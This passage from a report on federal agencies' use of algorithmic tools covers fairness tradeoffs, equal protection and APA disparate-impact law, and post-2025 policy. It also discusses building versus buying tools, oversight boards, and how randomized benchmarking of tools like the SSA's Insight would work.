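Here *p* is the share of the group who are violators, *v* is the share of flags that are correct, and *m* is the share of violators the tool misses. If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *v* and *m*, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is correct.

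Better engineering can reduce all of these errors, but it cannot remove the conflict while the tool remains imperfect. An agency has to choose which inequality matters most for each decision. For an intrusive investigation, it might prioritize equal false positive rates, because false positives subject innocent people to investigation. It should also be cautious about its estimates of *p*, because its records may reflect where it has looked most closely, as in predictive policing.

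### When correcting for race may be unlawful

Many computer scientists think a model needs information about race or sex to correct unfair results. Engstrom and colleagues saw that this approach was on a "collision course" with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which makes it very hard for government to treat people differently because of race.

"Government by Algorithm" illustrated the problem with two 2003 Supreme Court decisions on University of Michigan admissions. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* the Court allowed the law school to consider race as part of a flexible review of each applicant. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* it struck down an undergraduate system that automatically gave underrepresented minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale. The report raised the question of which system a model with 1,000 variables, one of them race, would resemble. Such a model applies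 a formula, as the undergraduate system did, but takes in far more about each person than a points table could.

The question has mattered much less since *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It held that the universities' goals were too vague for courts to measure and that their programs used race as a negative, relied on stereotypes and had no logical end point. The Court did not formally overrule *Grutter*, but agencies can no longer expect individual review to save a program that favors people by race. An agency that added race to a model to improve one group's scores would need a compelling reason, such as remedying specific unlawful discrimination, and would have to show that using race was necessary.

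Using racial data to test a tool is easier to defend, because nobody's result depends on their race. The agency could then make a change that applies to everyone. The IRS, for example, could pursue all unpaid tax. Someone might still object that the purpose was racial, so the agency should record its other reasons, such as recovering more money.

The report mistakenly describes *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) as an equal protection case. The Supreme Court decided it under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. The department had made women pay more into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The Court held that the statute protects each woman as an individual, and an individual woman might not live longer than a man.

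Title VII could therefore apply to a tool that the SSA used to hire staff, but not to one that assessed disability claims. For those claims the Constitution matters more, and courts scrutinize distinctions by sex less strictly than those by race. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a criminal risk score that took sex into account, because doing so made the score more accurate. The defendant based his challenge on due process, so the case does not settle the equal protection question.

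### Challenging unequal effects under the APA

Suppose the SSA improved its fast-track model with electronic health records. Applicants whose doctors kept compatible records might get benefits sooner, and some racial groups might have less access to such doctors. This would be a disparate impact, which occurs when a practice burdens one group more heavily without mentioning that group. A constitutional challenge would probably fail, because the Supreme Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose since *Washington v. Davis* (1976).

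The APA looks more promising, since an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important effect of its decision. Courts have considered such arguments on behalf of small broadcasters, kayakers and small pods of dolphins, though not all of these claims succeeded. According to *Disparate Limbo* (2021), by Ceballos, Engstrom and Ho, courts have mostly refused to consider them for racial groups, such as minority farmers whom the Department of Agriculture had denied loans.

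The obstacle is Section 704 of the APA, which allows review only where a person has no other adequate remedy in court. In *Women's Equity Action League v. Cavazos* (1990), a federal appeals court held that people complaining about discrimination in federally funded programs had such a remedy because they could sue under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations. Courts nevertheless continued to reject APA claims.

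Ceballos and colleagues argue that a remedy people cannot use is not adequate, so Section 704 should no longer block these claims. Their argument is persuasive, especially for a tool that a federal agency runs itself. Title VI is aimed at recipients of federal money, so it would offer little against the SSA's own model even if private individuals could enforce the regulations. When the 2020 report appeared, no court had explicitly considered whether *Sandoval* made APA claims available.

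Even if courts accepted the argument, an agency could still win under the APA by showing that it had considered the disparity and had a good reason to accept it. Challenges to enforcement tools would also have to overcome the presumption against review in *Heckler v. Chaney*.

### Federal policy since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority and the attorney general to begin repealing the Title VI regulations. The federal credit union regulator dropped disparate impact from its fair lending guide that September, and the Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations in December, according to Balls & Strikes, a commentary site critical of the changes.

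Supporters of this policy think the law went wrong decades ago. An article from the Federalist Society argues that Title VII has never imposed disparate-impact liability and that such liability is incompatible with core constitutional commitments. The first claim is hard to accept, because Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to specify how a plaintiff proves an unlawful practice "based on disparate impact". The constitutional argument is more serious, since an employer who fears liability may make decisions by race to even out its results. Neither argument defeats the APA claim, which rests on an agency's duty to consider the effects of its actions.

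An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. The lawyers de Kervor and Levine note that the Court recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Private plaintiffs can still bring those claims, but many people have relied on agencies instead. In 2023, individuals filed more civil rights complaints with three federal departments and agencies than in the entire federal court system, according to *Civil Rights Administration* (Archer and Schottenfeld, 2026).

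The order is about liability and does not forbid agencies from checking whether their tools make more mistakes for some groups, which they still have good reason to do. If a facial recognition system misidentifies darker-skinned travelers more often, the agency using it is making avoidable errors, and a traveler may be able to challenge the system's reliability under the APA without bringing a disparate-impact claim.

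## In-house expertise and independent checks

To find out whether a face-matching system makes more mistakes with some travelers than others, an agency needs staff who can test the system and enough access to test it. Having both depends partly on whether the agency builds or buys its tools.

### Building or buying a tool

A government contract works best when the agency can easily tell whether it got what it paid for. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of garbage collection, where anyone can see whether the contractor has done the job. A tool that ranks investment advisers is much harder to judge, because the SEC would have to investigate low-ranked advisers to find out what the tool had missed. A contractor could cut corners on such a tool for years before anyone noticed. Enforcement tools also need frequent updates as staff uncover new kinds of misconduct, but procurement is slow.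 Engstrom and colleagues think contractors are better suited to work such as merging databases or upgrading computers, which is technically difficult but has a result the agency can specify and check.

"Government by Algorithm" uses Insight as its main example of what an agency's own people can do. Kurt Glaze designed its flags around what he would have wanted to see as an adjudicator. He had the backing of Gerald Ray, an SSA appeals judge who rose to help run the appeals office. Ray got around the limits on hiring technologists by looking for lawyers who were also skilled in data analysis and computer science. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, James Ridgway insisted that the programmers building a new case system stay on site, because he feared they would otherwise deliver something two years later that nobody would use.

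Two purchased tools went less well. The Department of Homeland Security reported that it could not explain why iris scans were failing at the border, because the technology was proprietary. Officials could count the failures but not find out what to fix. At the Patent and Trademark Office, the contractor that supplied a tool for classifying applications also sold services to patent applicants, and advertised its work for the office to attract them. An applicant who knew how the tool sorted applications could try to steer theirs toward a unit that grants more patents. Engstrom and colleagues do not report that the contractor leaked anything, but such a contractor has reason to keep its methods secret from the public while sharing them with paying customers.

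Agencies also have good reasons to buy AI tools. Federal law caps salaries, so agencies often cannot afford the people who could build the most advanced tools. A contractor may also cost less, because it can hire and fire more freely and pay for results. An agency that wants a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will almost always have to buy access to one. Its own staff can still write the instructions, choose the test cases and decide how to use the answers.

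Agencies can also get help from universities and prize competitions. The Department of Veterans Affairs worked with Google's DeepMind on medical data after scrambling lab results and other sensitive details. In a competition, the agency pays only for success, but the winning entry may not suit the office that has to use it. For half of the 28 competitions in the 2019 survey, there was no public sign that the agency had adopted the result or planned to.

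None of this proves that in-house tools work better. The researchers sought out innovative tools, so Insight may be far better than the typical one. The survey counted in-house tools, but nobody compared a staff-built tool with a contractor's on the same cases. Government employment does not guarantee good work either, as DOGE's handling of the humanities grants showed. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion, also drawn by Engstrom and colleagues, that even an agency that buys its tools needs some technical staff of its own.

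### The risk of hollowing out

SEC investigators can be skeptical of the agency's Form ADV predictor. When it marks an adviser as high risk based on dozens of pages of disclosures, they want to know which part caused the result and why. Because they are free to ignore the tool, the agency's technologists have had to work on making it more explainable. The investigators' skepticism gives the SEC an internal check on a tool that judges will rarely examine.

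The check depends on investigators who know enough about fraud to doubt a score. Engstrom and colleagues warn that automation could "hollow out" this expertise. An agency might hire fewer investigators because the tool saves time, and the new ones might learn the job by working through its list. Eventually few people would know how to find a dishonest adviser without the tool, or would notice a kind of fraud that it missed. This is a prediction. The evidence that investigators challenge scores comes from what SEC technologists told the researchers. Staff cuts can also come before the tool, as they did at the IRS, which responded to cuts in its budget and workforce by spending over $400 million on a system that scores refund claims for fraud.

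In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo argue that Congress can justify giving broad powers to unelected officials largely because those officials have expertise and can use judgment in new situations. They think an agency that hands its decisions to software it does not understand weakens the legitimacy of its powers. This is a strong argument against buying an opaque tool and letting the experts go, but a weaker one against a staff-built aid such as Insight. It is also more useful to Congress than to a claimant in court, because an agency keeps its statutory powers even if its experts leave.

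### Staffing and purchasing since 2025

The federal government has since lost many people who could build or question these tools. More than 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications employees left in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). Early that year the Trump administration closed 18F, a team that helped agencies build and buy software, and turned the US Digital Service into DOGE, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The Digital Service had supplied the programmers for the veterans' appeals system.

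The losses went well beyond technologists. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that 18 major agencies shrank by more than 10% during 2025. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, lost 35% of its staff between December 2024 and March 2026, according to GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026). Of those who left, 57% had at least 11 years of service.

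Agencies are hiring again. Nextgov found that by February 2026, all six departments and agencies that had lost the most IT staff were advertising for more. The administration's US Tech Force aims to recruit an initial 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year terms, MeriTalk's Weslan Hansen reported. That is about one for every 20 people who left, though many of them had probably never worked on a predictive model. The short terms may matter more than the small number of recruits. Insight came out of a hiring strategy that took several years, and a recruit on a two-year term may leave soon after a tool goes into use.

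Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to work with minimal privileges under continuous monitoring and report back to staff. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop. Both were discussing IT and security, so their remarks are not evidence about benefits or enforcement, but staff shortages could weaken human review there too.

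An agency with few technologists has to rely more on its contracts. Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), advises agencies to keep sufficient rights to their data and avoid dependence on a single vendor. In December 2025, OMB added that large language models must put accuracy and objectivity first, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their internal rules (GovExec 2025). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a long-awaited contract clause for AI in the fall of 2026. *'Hallelujah'* (Will 2026) reports that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

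The most useful advice for a problem like the iris scanner is in Statement 20, ACUS's general guidance on AI from 2020. It told agencies not to sign contracts for proprietary systems unless they were confident that people inside and outside the agency would have adequate access to information about those systems. Under M-25-21, an agency that cannot see the code of a tool with serious effects on the public must test the tool another way, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. This testing can reveal that a tool fails, but not always why it fails.

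### Oversight by staff and by a board

Engstrom and colleagues hope that technologists inside an agency will build accountability into its tools, for instance by making them easy to audit. Before using a tool, an agency should also decide how to measure its success, in terms of the agency's mission as well as efficiency, and when to start over. Some agencies have stronger incentives to do this than others. The Food and Drug Administration can expect close attention from courts and the public. The SEC's choice of whom to investigate gets little attention from either, so its tools depend more on the professional ethics of the people who build them.

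A board could supervise those people. Engstrom and colleagues suggest creating a board inside each agency, or a separate agency to oversee the others. Technologists, lawyers and agency representatives on the board would monitor and investigate AI tools and recommend changes. Engstrom and Ho would also consider seats for academics and for outsiders such as disability rights groups. A board inside the SSA would understand disability claims but might hesitate to embarrass colleagues. A government-wide board would be more independent but would have to learn how hundreds of programs work.

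Any board would take up the time of the few people with AI skills. Engstrom and Ho suggest that similar agencies could share one. The SSA, the immigration courts and the Board of Veterans' Appeals, for example, all decide large numbers of individual cases. They see a more serious limit in what a board would know, because without data on how a tool changes decisions, its members would have little basis for their advice.

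### How benchmarking would work

The SEC's own tests could not show how much undiscovered wrongdoing its tools missed. The agency tested ATLAS, a tool for detecting insider trading, on past cases and found that it could predict all or nearly all the proven ones. But the SEC had already caught those traders, so the test did not cover any that both the staff and the tool had missed. In one regional office, technologists and enforcement staff checked how often examinations confirmed the problems that the Form ADV predictor flagged. This measures how reliable the tool's flags are, but it does not reveal wrongdoing by advisers it did not flag.

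Benchmarking is meant to fill this gap. The agency picks a random set of cases, has staff decide them without the tool, and compares the results with those from cases decided with the tool. The SSA could switch off Insight for some claims, and SEC investigators could fully investigate some advisers without seeing their risk scores. Because the cases are chosen at random, a large difference in results is probably due to the tool. Engstrom and Ho point out that an agency could benchmark a contractor's tool even if the code is secret. Regular benchmarking would also show when a tool has gone out of date, and would keep some staff practiced at working without it.

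Suppose the SSA randomly divides 4,000 draft decisions into two equal sets. Reviewers find errors in 12% of the drafts that staff wrote with the tool and 15% of those they wrote without it. The tool seems to cut the error rate by 3 percentage points, but some of that could be luck. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of cases in the two sets.

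| Cases in each set | Errors with the tool | Errors without it | Reduction | Margin | Plausible effect of the tool |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2,000 | 240 (12%) | 300 (15%) | 3 points | 2.1 points | 0.9 to 5.1 points lower |
| 200 | 24 (12%) | 30 (15%) | 3 points | 6.7 points | 3.7 points higher to 9.7 points lower |

With 2,000 cases in each set, the SSA can be fairly confident that the tool helps, but with only 200 it couldn't rule out that the tool makes decisions worse. Even the larger test would have only about 200 cases in each set from a group that makes up a tenth of claimants. Suppose the tool handles a rare illness badly and raises the error rate for people who have it from 15% to 20%, while lowering everyone else's to about 11%. The overall rate would still be 12%, so the tool would look like a success. The margin of error for the group would be 7.4 points, so the SSA could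 easily miss the 5-point increase. To detect it reliably, the SSA would have to include extra cases from that group.

Someone also has to judge which decisions were wrong. Judges' grant rates vary widely, so one reviewer's opinion would not be enough. The SSA could have several experienced people check each draft without telling them whether the author had used the tool. Engstrom and Ho warn that reviewers who are used to Insight may miss the same errors it does, which would make the tool seem better than it is. They recommend including people who had substantial experience before it was introduced. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might search harder for errors the tool cannot detect, while its supporters might judge it too leniently. Engstrom and Ho think teams would be less prone to these biases.

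An agency that benchmarks also gives up the tool's benefits in the cases it decides without the tool. In the example, those 2,000 decisions would contain about 60 extra errors, and some could make a disabled person lose their income. Engstrom and Ho reply that an agency cannot know whether a new tool has benefits until it has tested it. That argument is persuasive for a new tool but less so for one that has passed several tests. The SSA could limit the harm by correcting the errors reviewers find before it issues the decisions, so that claimants lose only time. At the SEC, the harm would fall on innocent advisers, since a random sample would include many of them and each would face a full investigation. Engstrom and Ho do not say how large the random set should be or how often an agency should repeat the test.

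### What ACUS and OMB have adopted

The official guidance since 2020 includes parts of these proposals but does not require benchmarking with a random set of cases.

| | Binding on agencies? | Oversight | Comparison with work done without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues (2020) | No | A board in each agency or over all of them | A random set of cases |
| ACUS, Statement 20 (2020) | No | Regular internal evaluation, alongside courts, Congress and auditors | Agencies may need to benchmark against the status quo |
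| ACUS on enforcement tools (2024) | No | Risk assessment, staff training and a way to complain | None |
| OMB, M-25-21 (2025) | Yes | A board of officials in each large agency, and an internal reviewer for high-impact tools | An estimate of benefits over existing processes, for high-impact tools |

ACUS's *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) goes further than the 2020 report by recommending that agencies, when notifying a company of an action in an investigation or audit, say whether an algorithmic tool provided a meaningful basis for that action. An adviser who learned from an SEC notice that a tool had been used this way would at least know to ask about it.

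M-25-21 matters more because agencies must follow it. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum but kept the chief AI officers and the special process for risky uses, as FedScoop reported. As of December 2026, OMB does not appear to have replaced it. M-25-21 calls a use of AI "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum safeguards for these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. They must stop using a tool that does not comply, unless it has a waiver or is part of a limited pilot.

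These requirements are substantial but leave much to the agency's judgment. The impact assessment comes before deployment, so its comparison with existing processes is partly a forecast. The independent reviewer must not have helped develop the tool, but works for the same agency. The chief AI officer can waive the safeguards and is also responsible for promoting AI. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes this role as that of an advocate. Agencies must now disclose waivers publicly, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes. But OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not use it to sue an agency for skipping a test.

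The definition of "high-impact" may also leave out tools that affect many people. Insight could fall outside it because a judge decides each claim. In August 2026 OPM advised that using AI to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that screening applicants is high-impact, but only when the output is a principal basis for the decision. Whether it is depends on how heavily staff rely on the output, and staff with automation bias may not realize how much they do.

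Agencies have complied unevenly. Large agencies had 90 days from April 2025 to set up their boards, but in September 2026 an inspector general found that the Small Business Administration still needed one (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). That same month, Cohn described a report that the IRS had hundreds of uses of AI and had not assessed the risks of some (*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, 2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue that the Department of Homeland Security has not met even the administration's minimal standards for transparency (*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, 2026).

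Engstrom and Ho proposed that agencies benchmark their AI tools by comparing the tools' choices with those staff make independently. In 2020 they knew of no serious attempt to do this for the SEC predictor's flags, and it is unclear whether any agency does it now. They suggested that Congress or the president could require benchmarking, or that courts could defer more to agencies that did it. Agencies have little reason to volunteer, because they would rather report that a tool works than find out that it doesn't. The IRS's random audits may already provide part of a benchmark, since they can find errors on returns that no tool would have selected. For a full benchmark, the IRS would also have to let staff choose some returns without the tool and compare the results.
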